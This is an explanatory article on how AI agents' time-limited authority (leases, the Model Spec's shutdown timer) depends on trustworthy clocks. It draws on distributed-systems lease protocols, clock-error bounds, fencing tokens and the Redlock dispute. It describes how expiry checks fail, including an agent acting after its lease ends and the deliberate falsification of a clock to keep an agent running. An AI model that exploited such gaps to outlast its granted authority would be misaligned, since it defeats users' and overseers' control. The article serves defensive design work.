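# Trustworthy time and the expiry of AI agents' authority

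## Why expiring authority depends on a clock

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as sending messages, running commands or buying things. It acts with authority that a person or system has given it. One way to limit that authority is to grant it as a lease, a right that ends after a set time unless someone renews it.

The usual alternative to a lease is to grant authority with no end date and withdraw it when necessary. Withdrawal requires a message, and it fails if the person forgets to send the message, the network is down, or the agent's software never processes it. A lease needs no message, because the authority ends if nobody does anything. But some part of the system has to detect that the lease has ended, so it needs the time, or at least a count of how much time has passed.

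### A booking task with a time limit

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, includes an example in which a user asks an assistant to plan and book a business trip from San Francisco to London for 15 to 18 March, paying through a saved travel account. Before booking anything, the assistant restates the task and asks for the go-ahead. The task covers flights, three nights in a hotel near Canary Wharf and local transport, with a budget of $4,000 and all reservations to be completed within 24 hours. Suppose the user approves at 18:00 UTC (coordinated universal time, the world's reference time) on 5 December.

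Agents already make purchases like these. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, introduces ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent pay for a hotel booking. The user first reviews the merchant, items, total and card, and authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. This design hardly needs a lease, because the user is present at payment. The 24-hour limit suits a user who wants to approve the whole trip once and then do something else.

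In the London case, the user is the issuer, the person or system that grants authority and can renew it. The agent is the holder, which acts under that authority. The checker compares the current time with the expiry time before an action goes ahead. It may be the agent itself, the program that runs the agent, or a service that the agent calls.

"Within 24 hours" is a duration expiry, a length of time counted from the grant. The issuer could set the same limit as a deadline expiry, written as a date and time (18:00 UTC on 6 December). The checker needs a clock that shows the right date and time to apply the deadline. To apply the duration, it doesn't need the date, only the moment of the grant and a clock that runs at the right speed.

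Each form is also ambiguous in its own way. The assistant in OpenAI's example proposes 24 hours. If the user replies six hours later, the exchange doesn't specify whether the period runs from the proposal or the reply. A deadline avoids this problem but depends on a time zone. A checker that read "18:00" as San Francisco time would let the agent continue for eight hours past 18:00 UTC.

Computers keep time in two ways that correspond roughly to the two forms. A wall clock gives the date and time, and a person or program can set it forward or back. A monotonic clock only counts forward, measuring elapsed time without a date, so it suits a duration. If someone sets the computer's wall clock back three hours during the booking task, the monotonic count is unaffected. But the count usually restarts when the machine does, so a program that restarts in the tenth hour of the task must compare a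 stored record of when the grant began with a wall clock.

No two clocks agree exactly. Clock skew is the difference between two clocks' readings at the same moment, and it matters most when one machine writes a deadline and another reads it. If the user's laptop shows 18:00:00 when the travel company's server shows 18:00:40, the skew is 40 seconds. Clock drift is the rate at which a clock gains or loses time, and it matters when a single machine measures a duration. If the laptop loses two seconds a day, drift adds two seconds of error over a 24-hour lease.

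### Where the check can sit

The service that the agent calls can check whether the agent's authority has expired. When the agent asks the travel company to book a room, it presents a credential (often called an access token), a piece of data showing that the account's owner has given it access. Many credentials include an expiry time. On each request, the company's server compares that time with its own clock and refuses the request if the time has passed. The time on the agent's own machine doesn't affect this check. But the machine that wrote the expiry time into the credential also relied on a clock. If that clock was ten minutes ahead of the travel company's, the credential works for ten minutes longer than the issuer intended. An agent that books directly with an airline, a hotel and a car firm deals with three servers, each with its own clock.

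The expiry can also be checked by the host program, the ordinary software that runs the model. A language model only produces output; the host program supplies its input and carries out the actions specified in its output. It can therefore compare the time with the expiry before each action, whether a hotel booking or a change to a file, and refuse everything after 18:00. This check relies on the clock of the machine running the host program, which may be a server in a data centre or the user's own laptop.

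Engineers already use this arrangement for smaller units of work. *REQ-F-011*, a requirement in a specification for command-line tools, obliges the surrounding framework to terminate any command that exceeds its time limit, even if the command has no timeout logic of its own. One acceptance test uses a command that sleeps indefinitely, which must exit no more than five seconds after the limit. Nobody can rely on a stuck command to stop itself, and much the same reasoning applies to an agent absorbed in a long task. (The "wall-clock timeout" in the requirement is a limit on real elapsed time, as opposed to processor time, so a monotonic clock can measure it.)

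Finally, the model itself can check whether its authority has expired. For example, a user might write that all reservations must be complete within 24 hours and rely on the model to stop. A language model has no internal clock, so it can use the current time only if its input includes it, such as a date that the host program puts at the start of the conversation or the result of a command that gets the time from the operating system. The check then depends on the clock that supplied the latest reading, and that reading goes out of date as the work continues. Without a reading, the model has to guess, and language models are poor at guessing the date.

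A check inside the model is the weakest of these arrangements, but it is the only one available when the user states the limit in conversation and no software copies it into a credential or a timer.

### What a credential's expiry leaves uncovered

Giving the agent a credential that expires after 24 hours and leaving the rest to the services is not enough, because the credential and the user's permission are separate, even when both are set to end at the same time. The saved travel account existed before the London trip and will exist after it, and a login to it might stay valid for a month. Even a credential that lasts one hour can give an agent access for weeks, because software often renews short-lived credentials automatically without asking the account's owner.

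The permission can also end before its time is up. Suppose the agent has booked everything by 21:00 on the first evening, or the client in Canary Wharf cancels the meetings at midnight. The reason for the permission is gone, but the travel company's server will keep accepting requests because each carries a valid credential and the server has no record of what the permission was for. A credential that expires too early does harm too. If it runs out in the sixth hour and nothing renews it, the agent may have bought the flights but be unable to book the hotel, even though its permission lasts another eighteen hours.

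Some actions involve no expiring credential. The side effects that OpenAI tells its models to minimise include deleting files on a user's computer, sending web requests that contain sensitive data, delegating to a sub-agent (a further agent that works for the first), and even generating text, which can use up the user's time and money. An operating system checks whether a program may delete a file, but ordinary file permissions have no end time. If the booking agent deletes a folder of old itineraries in the thirtieth hour, no outside service can refuse, so only the host program or the model can apply the 24-hour limit.

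This is a reason to apply the expiry to the agent's authority as a whole and use credentials as one way to enforce it. OpenAI did this in the Model Spec.

### The shutdown timer in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI added its principle on agents' autonomy on 12 September 2025, in connection with the release of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) compare the assistant to a consultant working for a client under an agreed scope of work, and mention agreement on permitted actions, subgoals and costs. In the full text, in the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI also writes that every scope "must include a shutdown timer" and that once the timer runs out, the assistant must stop acting until someone confirms a new scope. The scope is thus a lease that the user or developer issues and the assistant holds.

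The rule has "root" authority, the highest level in the Model Spec, so no user, developer or system message can override it. A user may presumably choose a long time limit but may not omit it. OpenAI also requires an assistant that hands part of the job to sub-agents or outside parties to hold them to the same scope, so several machines, each with its own clock, may have to apply the same expiry. OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, so they may not always follow the rule.

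For the sake of "validation, enforcement, and auditing by the platform", scopes should take a semi-structured form. OpenAI offers as an example a record named `ScopeOfAutonomy`, with these fields:

- `allowed_tools`
- `latest_time`
- `max_cost`
- `tool_constraints`
- `additional_details`, in free text

The mention of the platform suggests that software around the model checks the expiry, while the assistant is responsible for stopping. An agent with both safeguards is safer than an agent with only one, provided both use the same expiry time.

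In the London trip example, the assistant proposes a duration, but the name `latest_time` suggests that the expiry is a deadline. Someone has to convert 24 hours into 18:00 UTC on 6 December, which requires a correct clock reading at the moment of the grant. In the Model Spec's other example of a scope, a user who has switched on an "auto-apply code" option asks for a fix to a memory leak. That exchange includes no time limit, so the product would have to supply one.

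The rule depends on the assistant or the platform having the current time, but the section on autonomy does not say where the time comes from. OpenAI defines a message as having a role, a recipient, content, settings and an end-of-turn marker, with no field for the time. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI asks the assistant to consider the time between messages when judging whether a user has changed the subject, so it evidently assumes that the model receives this information, perhaps as text in the content of a message.

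A time limit is harder for the agent to keep to than `max_cost`. The agent can stay within $4,000 by adding up the prices of its purchases, which appear in the conversation as it works. Elapsed time appears there only if a program writes it in.

OpenAI's chain of command ranks whose instructions the assistant should follow when they conflict, such as the developer's or the user's. It does not establish which source to trust for a fact such as the current time. Tool output has no authority by default under this ranking, yet a tool that reads the operating system's clock could well be the best evidence of the time that the model can get.

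OpenAI has since rewritten the document and reorganised it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 29 October 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. Two of the changes he reports concern agents' authority. The principle on controlling side effects moved from root to user level, so users can now explicitly override it, and under a new section, the model should support oversight, correction and attempts to shut it down. The timer rule comes from the 2025 text, and the rewrite may have changed its wording or authority level.

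### Late action and early stop

A checker with the wrong time can allow an action after authority has lapsed (late action) or stop one while authority is still valid (early stop). If the host program's clock is 20 minutes behind, it shows 17:55 at 18:15, and the program lets the agent buy a ticket after its authority has lapsed. If the clock is 20 minutes ahead, it shows 18:05 at 17:45, and the program refuses a hotel booking that the user had authorised. A mistake about when the 24 hours began can cause either error, even if every clock is correct.

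Late actions cause harm largely because the issuer has relied on the expiry. At 18:05 the user sees no flight confirmation, concludes that the agent has finished without finding a flight, and books one by telephone. Ten minutes later the agent buys a second, non-refundable ticket. The user had good reason to assume the agent was inactive after 18:00, since a lease exists to make that assumption safe. Other late actions do little harm. For example, a late hotel reservation with free cancellation is only a brief annoyance.

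An agent that stops early stays within its limits, but it can leave a task half done. If it has booked flights but no hotel, the user may be worse off than if it had never started, particularly if nobody notices before March. The agent can often fix this easily by reporting where it stopped and asking for two more hours, but only if the issuer can answer. If the user is asleep in San Francisco, the agent waits until morning, and the fare or the room may be gone by then.

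An issuer who worries more about late action than early refusal can add a safety margin. If authority expires at 18:00, for example, the checker can refuse new bookings from 17:30. A clock that is less than half an hour slow then can't cause a late booking. But a checker with an accurate clock will always stop half an hour early, and one with a fast clock will stop even earlier. For a given clock, a margin that reduces late action increases early refusal, and the smallest safe margin depends on how slow the checker's clock can be.

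## Leases between machines whose clocks disagree

Two machines often time the same lease. The holder's machine must stop acting when the lease ends, and the issuer's machine will then do something that is safe only if the holder has stopped. Suppose the user's software gives the London booking to agent A, and will give it to agent B if A has not reported back when its authority ends. If A is still working when B starts, the user may pay for two sets of tickets.

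To rule this out, the holder must stop acting by the time the issuer starts to rely on it having stopped. This safety condition depends on the order of the two events, not on the correct time. If both machines' clocks are 20 minutes slow, A stops and B starts at 18:20 instead of 18:00, so the two never overlap. But A still stops 20 minutes late, which matters if the user or an airline was relying on 18:00. Some leases therefore need the right time as well as agreement between the two machines.

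### The first leases

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the technique for a file system in which workstations kept local copies of files stored on a central server. A workstation with a ten-second lease on a file could reread its copy without asking the server. The server let nobody change the file until each leaseholder had agreed or its lease had run out. A workstation that crashed or lost its connection could therefore delay a change by at most ten seconds. In this system, the server is the issuer and the workstation is the holder.

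The holder gets less time than the issuer grants. Gray and Cheriton write the term at the server as `t_s` and the effective term at the workstation as `t_c`:

`t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2 m_proc) − ε)`

The message that carries the lease takes `m_prop` to cross the network. The server takes `m_proc` to process it on sending, and the workstation takes the same time on receiving. By the time the workstation can use the lease, the server has already been counting for `m_prop + 2 m_proc`. The last term, `ε`, is an allowance for the difference between the two clocks. The workstation shortens its lease by `ε` in case its clock is behind the server's.

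For a ten-minute lease with `t_s` = 600 s, `m_prop` = 0.05 s, `m_proc` = 0.005 s and `ε` = 2 s, the message delay is 0.05 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.06 s, so the effective term is 600 − 0.06 − 2 = 597.94 s. The holder loses about a third of one per cent of the term, nearly all of it to the allowance for clock disagreement. With the same delays and `ε`, a ten-second lease has an effective term of 7.94 s, and a two-second lease has none. Gray and Cheriton point out that a lease with no effective term is worse than no lease, because the server still delays changes while the workstation gains nothing. So an issuer who wants an agent's authority to lapse within a second or two of the last renewal needs clocks that agree to a small fraction of a second.

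Gray and Cheriton then consider clock failures. If the server's clock runs fast, its count reaches 600 too soon, and it lets someone change the file while the workstation is still within its term. If the workstation's clock runs slow, it keeps using its copy after the lease has ended at the server. Either fault breaks the safety condition. If the server's clock runs slow or the workstation's runs fast, the lease ends at the workstation first. The workstation then requests an extension sooner than it needs to, and the only effect is extra traffic.

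Early expiry is more disruptive for an AI agent than for a workstation. A workstation renews its lease in milliseconds without human help, whereas an agent may have to wait for its issuer to wake up. A slow issuer clock also delays the handover to agent B. But a designer who knows which faults are dangerous can choose margins that make the less dangerous ones more likely instead.

Gray and Cheriton judged clock failures much less common than crashes or lost messages. Google's experience two decades later was similar. *Spanner* (Corbett, Dean and colleagues, 2013), which describes the company's worldwide database, reports that bad processors were six times more likely than bad clocks. Both comparisons concern accidental faults, but someone who wants an agent to keep running may falsify a clock on purpose.

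### Sending a duration or a deadline

Gray and Cheriton assumed that clocks agreed to within `ε`, but their leases need only a known bound on each clock's drift. With that bound, the server can send the lease as a duration, and the clocks don't have to show the same time. If the expiry is a deadline, the holder has to compare it with a wall clock that agrees with the issuer's.

Engineers usually give drift in parts per million, where one part per million is a microsecond gained or lost each second. A clock that is off by 20 parts per million gains or loses 1.7 seconds in 24 hours. If the issuer's clock gains that much and the holder's loses it, they end the day 3.5 seconds apart. Real clocks can do better. *Set the time reference on your EC2 instance*, a guide for customers who rent virtual machines from Amazon Web Services, shows one sample reading of a clock running 3.7 parts per million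 slow before correction and another of a clock running 2.9 fast, each about 0.3 seconds a day. Google made a far more cautious assumption for Spanner of 200 parts per million, or 17 seconds a day.

An error in setting a clock can be much larger than the error from drift. If the holder's wall clock is five minutes slow, the agent can act until 18:05 under an 18:00 deadline, even if the clock runs at a steady rate. A clock would have to lose about 3,500 parts per million, more than 170 times the figure in the example, to drift by five minutes in 24 hours. A holder that counts the 24 hours on a monotonic clock avoids the setting error.

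Shortening a lease limits the error from clock drift, but it does little about a badly set clock if each renewal carries a new deadline. At 20 parts per million, a clock drifts only 12 milliseconds in ten minutes. But if a ten-minute lease expires at a deadline, a holder whose clock is five minutes behind will keep acting for fifteen minutes.

All this favours durations when the issuer and the holder deal with each other directly. But the travel company's server receives only the credential that the agent presents, and it cannot calculate when "24 hours" ends without a starting time, which would have to come from another machine's wall clock. A credential that several services will check therefore needs a deadline and some assurance about clock skew. Delegation also complicates durations. If the booking agent passes the hotel search to a sub-agent after ten hours, it must pass on only the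 remaining 14 hours, less an allowance for the time the message takes.

A bound on clock drift is an assumption about hardware, and it can fail. Google Cloud's *TrueTime and external consistency* covers Spanner Omni, a version of the Spanner database that customers run on their own machines. Spanner Omni requires clocks with a known bound on their rate error. With some exceptions, Google does not support its timekeeping software while a running virtual machine is being moved between hosts, and it lists such moves and suspended machines among the possible causes of clock-rate violations. An agent's host program may well run on a virtual machine that can be moved or suspended.

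### When the holder should start counting

A holder that receives a duration has to decide when it began. If the holder counts from the moment the reply arrives, it starts later than the issuer did, usually by a fraction of a second. But if the reply spends 40 seconds in a queue, the holder's count will end 40 seconds after the issuer's. The formula for the effective term subtracts this delay, but the holder can't measure how long a one-way message took unless its clock agrees with the sender's, and using a duration was meant to avoid the need for that agreement.

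The holder can avoid the problem by counting from when it sent its request. The issuer can't grant the lease until the request arrives, so the holder's count always starts first, however long either message takes. The holder loses some time at the end of the lease, because its count includes the request's travel time as well as the reply's. In Spanner, for example, servers grant ten-second leases to whichever of them is acting as leader, and a would-be leader reads its clock before it sends the request.

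This rule works well for exchanges between programs, which take milliseconds, but badly when a person has to approve the request. If the assistant proposes the London trip at noon and the user agrees at 18:00, counting from the proposal uses up six of the 24 hours. Once the user has agreed, the host program could instead query the issuer's server for the time left on the lease. If the answer is 23 hours, 59 minutes and 50 seconds, the program counts that down from the moment it sent the query. The server calculated the figure after that moment, so apart from clock drift the countdown can't end too late. The same query would let a program resume safely after a restart.

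Sometimes the issuer starts the exchange, so there is no request to count from. *Bodega* (Hu, Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2025), a protocol that keeps copies of a database consistent, handles this by having the issuer send a guard message first. The holder starts a timer when the message arrives, replies, and accepts the lease only if it arrives before the timer runs out. The issuer therefore knows the latest time the holder could have accepted, and can calculate a safe expiry even if the holder's acknowledgement is lost.

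### Margins on both sides

Even when both counts start safely, the clocks can drift apart. Bodega's machines therefore share an allowance, `t_Δ`, for how far two clocks can diverge during the lease. The holder stops using the lease at `t_lease − t_Δ`, and an issuer that has lost contact waits until `t_lease + t_Δ` before treating it as expired. This keeps the issuer's expiry "never earlier than" the holder's without synchronised clocks. The default lease lasts 2.5 seconds, and the machines renew it through the heartbeats they already exchange every 120 milliseconds.

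*LeaseGuard* (Davis, Demirbas and Deng, 2025) uses a similar pair of margins, where `ε` is the most any clock can gain or lose over the lease. For a 24-hour lease and clocks accurate to within 20 parts per million, `ε` is about 1.7 seconds. The holder stops when its timer is 1.7 seconds short of 24 hours, and the issuer reassigns the job when its own timer is 1.7 seconds past 24 hours. Even if the holder's clock runs as slow as allowed and the issuer's runs as fast as allowed, the holder has stopped by the time the issuer reassigns the job.

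An issuer can also take more of the margin itself, so that the holder doesn't have to stop early. If the user's software lets A work until 18:00 and waits until 18:10 to start B, A loses no working time, and a clock on A that is five minutes slow doesn't lead to double booking. When B is needed, though, it starts ten minutes later. The extra wait helps only with harm that comes from the issuer's own next step, so it doesn't help if A must stop spending at 18:00 for another reason, such as a budget that closes then.

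LeaseGuard is designed for Raft, a protocol in which a group of database servers elects a leader and copies the leader's changes to the rest. A leader that has lost its connection may go on answering requests after the others have replaced it, and a lease limits how long it can do so. But the new leader normally has to wait for the old lease to end. In TiDB, a database that uses Raft, this wait leaves the data unavailable for ten seconds after an election, according to Davis and colleagues. They add that about half of the 200,000 server groups in MongoDB's public cloud service hold an election each week. An operator with 200,000 agents would also see problems every day that are rare for any one agent.

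Programmers still get the arithmetic of leases wrong, even though it is short. Davis and colleagues list lease faults in two Raft implementations, HashiCorp's and etcd's. Users had reported the faults in 2016 and 2024, and the reports were still open when the paper was written. In etcd, a miscalculated timeout can let a server return out-of-date data.

### What timers cannot do

In LeaseGuard, each change that the leader copies to the other servers also acts as the leader's lease. The leader starts a timer when it records the change, before any other server can have it, and the others start theirs when their copies arrive. The leader's timer therefore runs out first. With the margins above, ordinary timers are enough for this part of the protocol.

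They are not enough for an optimisation in which a new leader answers some requests under the remainder of the old leader's lease. Suppose server X is the leader and holds a lease. The other servers replace X with Y and then, before Y has made any changes, replace Y with Z. A network failure prevents Y from learning of Z's election. Y keeps answering requests under what is left of X's lease, and Z waits for that lease to end before completing any changes. Each measures the lease from when it received its copy of X's last entry. If Y's copy arrived later than Z's, Z can start making changes while Y's timer is still running, and Y will give out old data.

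To prevent this, X has to write the time into the entry, and every server needs a clock with a reliable limit on its error. Y and Z can then judge the lease's age from the same recorded time.

A sub-agent could end up in Y's position if it counted the booking agent's lease from the moment it learned of the lease. While the booking agent is running, the sub-agent can ask how much time is left. If the booking agent has crashed and only a stored record of the lease survives, the record must contain a time that another machine can compare with its own clock.

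### Clocks that report their own error

Google's TrueTime, which Corbett and colleagues describe, gives the time as an interval, from `earliest` to `latest`, that is guaranteed to contain the true time, whereas an ordinary clock gives a single time with no error bound. Each data centre has several time servers, most with satellite receivers and the rest with atomic clocks, because the two kinds of equipment fail for different reasons. A program on every machine polls several of these servers every 30 seconds and rejects any whose times are inconsistent with the rest. Between polls, it widens the interval on each side by 200 microseconds per second, the assumed worst-case clock drift. Network delay accounts for about 1 millisecond of possible error in either direction, and drift adds 6 milliseconds over 30 seconds, so the total grows from about 1 to 7 milliseconds before falling back at the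 next poll.

AWS's *ClockBound* is free software that does the same job on Linux. For a machine that sets its clock over the network, it calculates the largest possible error as follows:

`error bound = |local offset| + root dispersion + root delay / 2`

The local offset is the correction the machine has yet to apply to its clock. Root dispersion is the error that drift has added at each server between the machine and the reference clock, and root delay is the round-trip time to that reference. The bound includes only half the delay because the machine can measure the whole round trip but not how it divided between the two directions, and assuming an even split can be wrong by at most half the round trip. In one set of sample readings in AWS's guide, the offset is 2 microseconds, the dispersion is 225 and the delay is 363, which gives a bound of about 408 microseconds.

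*Spanner under the hood* (Judd, 2023) updates the error figures for TrueTime's data-centre clocks, and *Democratizing and Scaling Accurate Time for Distributed Applications* (Ridoux and Levinson, 2025) reports the clock accuracy that Amazon's customers can get.

| Clock | Possible error, either way | Source |
|---|---|---|
| TrueTime, 2013 | 1 to 7 milliseconds | Corbett and colleagues |
| TrueTime, 2023 | under 1 millisecond, 99% of the time | Judd |
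| Amazon, ordinary network time, 2026 | 401 microseconds (one sample) | AWS |
| Amazon, enhanced network time, 2026 | 91 microseconds (one sample) | AWS |
| Amazon, hardware clock, 2025 | about 20 microseconds | Ridoux and Levinson |

AWS's guide also gives a sample reading of 5 microseconds for the hardware clock. It isn't a safe limit on the error, because AWS's *Compare timestamps for your Linux instances* warns that standard time software underestimates the possible error when it reads the hardware clock directly.

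Machines can agree more closely with each other than with the outside world. *Firefly* (Dalal and Li, 2026) describes a Google system that keeps the clocks in network cards within 10 nanoseconds of one another and separately synchronises the whole group to UTC. Its error against UTC is well below the 100 microseconds that regulators allow financial exchanges. Spanner Omni uses no satellite receivers or atomic clocks. It uses one database server's clock as the reference, and every other machine calculates its interval from drift and the round-trip time to that server. The safety condition requires only this internal agreement, so a company that runs both the issuer and the agents could use a similar arrangement.

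A booking agent's 24-hour lease doesn't need microsecond accuracy. AWS chose its default settings for Windows machines to keep drift within one second, which would be ample. An error-reporting clock is useful here mainly because the program can read the current limit on the clock's error instead of assuming one. Ridoux and Levinson recount that YugabyteDB, another database, used to allow for clocks up to 500 milliseconds apart. A fixed allowance is larger than necessary when the clocks are good, and a program that relies on it gets no warning when they are worse than expected.

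### The rule for each side

With such a clock, the interval determines the margins. Suppose a lease expires at time E. The holder may act only while `latest` is before E, because the true time is never later than `latest`. The issuer may reassign the job only after `earliest` has passed E, because the true time is never earlier than `earliest`. The holder therefore always stops by E and the issuer always acts after it, even if one machine's clock is much worse than the other's.

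Suppose E is 18:00:00, agent A's clock is accurate to within 2 seconds, and the issuer's is accurate to within 3. A stops when its clock shows 17:59:58, which is between 17:59:56 and 18:00:00 in true time. The issuer starts agent B just after its own clock shows 18:00:03, which is between 18:00:00 and 18:00:06 in true time. The gap can range from almost zero to ten seconds, but the two agents never overlap. If the travel company's server is the checker, it should follow the holder's rule and refuse a booking once its own `latest` reaches E.

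Spanner combines this rule with the earlier point about when to start counting. For a lease of length L, the holder takes `earliest` just before it sends the request, and its lease ends L after that. The issuer takes `latest` after the request arrives, and its version ends L after that. The proof that the holder finishes first is a chain of inequalities:

`holder's earliest + L ≤ time sent + L ≤ time received + L ≤ issuer's latest + L`

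The outer steps hold because each interval contains the true time, and the middle step holds because a message can't arrive before it leaves. The issuer makes no new grant until its `earliest` has passed the right-hand side. The guarantee covers only the moment when the holder checks its clock, so an agent that stalls between checking and acting can still act late.

The proof also fails if either interval does not contain the true time. Davis and colleagues note that in LeaseGuard, wrong bounds can lead two servers to each treat the lease as their own. Google guards against this by removing any machine whose clock rate goes outside the assumed limit, but an agent on a user's laptop has no operator to do this.

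A clock that loses contact with its reference is less dangerous if it reports the loss. Its error interval widens, so the lease holder stops sooner and the issuer waits longer. ClockBound also returns a status that shows whether the clock is still synchronised. According to Yugabyte's *Achieving Precise Clock Synchronization on AWS*, a YugabyteDB server crashes if Amazon's service can't supply an error bound.

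Losing precision can still stop useful work. Google Cloud's *release notes* (2026) record a June 2026 fix for a fault in Spanner Omni that had made the uncertainty interval spike as time servers repeatedly handed over to one another. If a similar fault left both machines in the booking example uncertain by an hour, A would stop at 17:00 by its own clock, and the issuer could not start B until its own clock had passed 19:00.

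## Agents that are paused between checking the time and acting

An agent with an accurate clock can still act after its lease expires. Suppose it reads the clock at 17:59, with a minute left on its lease, stops running for two minutes, and then acts at 18:01 based on the old reading. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, in which a condition is true when the program checks it but has become false by the time the program relies on it. A safety margin for clock error covers a pause only if the pause is shorter than the margin, and pauses have no fixed upper limit.

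### A lock holder that stops running

Kleppmann (2016), a researcher in distributed systems, set out the problem in a critique of Redlock, an algorithm for issuing locks with the database Redis. A lock gives one program at a time the right to use something, such as a file. Redlock's locks expire, so they are leases. In Kleppmann's scenario, two client programs want to change the same file:

1. Client 1 obtains the lease and reads the file.
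2. The software that runs client 1 halts it to reclaim unused memory (garbage collection).
3. The lease expires during the halt. Client 2 obtains it and changes the file.
4. Client 1 resumes at the instruction where it stopped and writes its own version over client 2's.

An agent that is paused after checking the time can act after its authority has expired, even if every clock is right. Kleppmann reports that HBase, a widely used database, once had this kind of bug, and that garbage collection has sometimes paused programs for several minutes.

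Checking the expiry again just before writing doesn't solve the problem, because the program can pause between that check and the write. Besides garbage collection, a program can stall while it waits for a disk or a busy processor, or because someone sends it a stop signal. The network can also delay a request after the program has sent it. In one incident at GitHub, the network held up messages for about 90 seconds, long enough for a request sent within a lease to arrive after the lease had expired.

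How much this matters depends on what the lock is for. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that only prevent duplicate work from locks that prevent damage. If two agents both search for hotels in Canary Wharf, the user pays a few cents more, but if both buy flights, the user pays for duplicate tickets.

### Fencing tokens

Kleppmann's remedy is the fencing token, a number that rises each time the lock service grants the lease. Client 1 receives 33 and client 2 receives 34, and each sends its number with every request. The server stores the highest number it has processed and rejects any request with a lower one, which requires no clock. When client 1 resumes and sends a write with 33, the server has already processed 34, so it rejects the write. The developers of etcd, a data store that also issues leases, published two small programs that anyone can use to reproduce the fault and the remedy.

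A fencing token enforces the order of lease holders but not the time at which a lease expires. If client 1 wakes after its lease has ended but before the server has received token 34, the server still accepts client 1's write. Kleppmann advises using tokens on every access to the resource, which shortens the period in which this can happen. If client 2 presents token 34 when it first reads the file, the server rejects token 33 from then on.

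For the London trip, suppose agent A holds token 33 and its lease ends at 18:00, when agent B takes over with token 34. A stalls, wakes at 18:01 and books a flight. The airline accepts the booking because it hasn't seen a higher number. B books at 18:05 with 34, which is also valid, and the user has two tickets. To prevent this, the issuer's software would have to register 34 with the airline before B starts work. But tokens can only protect a handover. If no agent takes over from A, the airline never sees a higher number, so A's token works indefinitely even though its lease ended at 18:00.

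### The dispute over Redlock

Under Redlock, a client requests a lock from five independent Redis servers and holds it if at least three agree. Kleppmann objected that Redlock doesn't generate increasing numbers to use as fencing tokens, and that it is unsafe when timing goes wrong.

In one example, client 1 obtains the lock from the first three of five servers and can't reach the others. The third server's clock jumps forward, so its grant expires early. Client 2 then obtains the lock from the third, fourth and fifth servers, and both clients have a majority. In the other example, all five servers grant the lock to client 1, which pauses before it reads their replies. The grants expire and client 2 obtains the lock. Client 1 then resumes and reads the five replies granting it the lock.

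Salvatore Sanfilippo, who designed Redlock and blogs as antirez (2016), replied the next day. His answer to the second example is convincing. A Redlock client reads the clock before it requests the lock and again after the replies arrive, and it discards the lock if too much time has passed. Client 1 would therefore discard its five confirmations. But Sanfilippo accepted that a halt after the second reading recreates Kleppmann's original scenario, and he argued that every lock with an automatic expiry has this weakness. He was also right about this, but it supports Kleppmann's general point more than it defends Redlock.

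On clock jumps, Kleppmann had the better case. Redis timed its expiries with the wall clock. Sanfilippo answered that operators should avoid sudden changes to it, and that Redlock needs only machines that count at roughly the same rate, for example five seconds to within 10%. He nevertheless agreed that Redis should switch to a monotonic clock and promised to make the change within weeks. The documentation of Valkey, a later offshoot of Redis, still carries a warning that its expiries don't use one and that a clock shift could let two programs acquire the same lock. (Valkey marks the page as under review.)

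They disagreed most about tokens. Sanfilippo thought it odd to assume that a resource can reject outdated requests, since anyone with such a resource hardly needs a strong lock. He pointed out that many resources can't do this, including outside services and physical objects. This is a serious limitation for AI agents, which mostly act through other companies' services. An airline, for example, is unlikely to keep track of its customers' fencing tokens. However, the lock is no safer just because a resource can't check tokens.

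Sanfilippo also suggested a substitute that uses the random identifier attached to each Redlock lock. A client writes its identifier to the resource when it starts work, and later makes its change only if the identifier is still there. This detects interference, but random identifiers have no order. If client 1 pauses before writing its identifier and resumes after client 2 has written one, client 1 overwrites client 2's identifier. Client 1's change then goes through even though its lock has expired, and the change from client 2, which holds the valid lock, fails.

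Kleppmann conceded that the reply made some good points but stood by his conclusions. Later guidance has moved closer to his view on tokens. *The Redlock Algorithm*, an undated page on Sanfilippo's site, recommends them for critical applications, and Valkey's developers recommend them for any distributed lock. Neither Kleppmann nor Sanfilippo thought a lock holder could rule out acting late by checking its own clock.

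### Clocks that stop while the machine sleeps

A holder that wakes after its lease has ended should at least find this out at its next check. But some monotonic clocks stop counting while the machine sleeps, so a holder that reads one may still treat its lease as valid.

On Linux, `CLOCK_MONOTONIC` excludes time the system spends suspended and `CLOCK_BOOTTIME` includes it, according to *clock_getres(2)* in the Linux Programmer's Manual. In the manual's sample output, `CLOCK_MONOTONIC` has counted 14 hours 33 minutes since the machine started and `CLOCK_BOOTTIME` has counted 20 hours 11 minutes, so the machine had been asleep for about 5 hours 38 minutes. Microsoft's *Interrupt Time* draws the same distinction for Windows, where "unbiased" interrupt time excludes sleep and hibernation. Apple's *continuous* describes a clock for Swift programs that keeps counting during sleep, and a comment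 in Apple's system source code distinguishes two lower-level counters in the same way.

| System | Stops during sleep | Keeps counting |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | `CLOCK_MONOTONIC` | `CLOCK_BOOTTIME` |
| Windows | `QueryUnbiasedInterruptTime` | `GetTickCount64` |
| Apple | `mach_absolute_time` | `mach_continuous_time` |

Suppose the host program runs on the user's laptop and times the 24-hour booking lease with `CLOCK_MONOTONIC`. If the laptop sleeps for eight hours overnight, the count reaches 24 hours at 02:00 UTC on 7 December, eight hours after the authority should have ended. Sleep always makes the lease expire late, and the delay can be thousands of times larger than the second or two the same clock might drift in a day.

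### Virtual machines that resume in the past

Many agents run on virtual machines, which are simulated computers (guests) that share a physical one (the host). A host can stop a guest without the guest's operating system going through its sleep procedure, so the guest has no record of the pause. In crosvm, a program for running virtual machines, the guest needs a special driver for its `CLOCK_BOOTTIME` to include the time it was stopped by the host. `CLOCK_BOOTTIME` may therefore be wrong on a virtual machine even though it is correct on a laptop.

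A snapshot can cause a longer gap. The host saves the guest's memory and device state to a file and loads it later, perhaps on another physical machine. According to an older manual for Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, a restored guest's wall clock resumes from the time of the snapshot until something in the guest corrects it. Until then, an expiry set as a deadline fails as badly as one set as a duration, because the wall clock leaves out the time between the snapshot and the restore.

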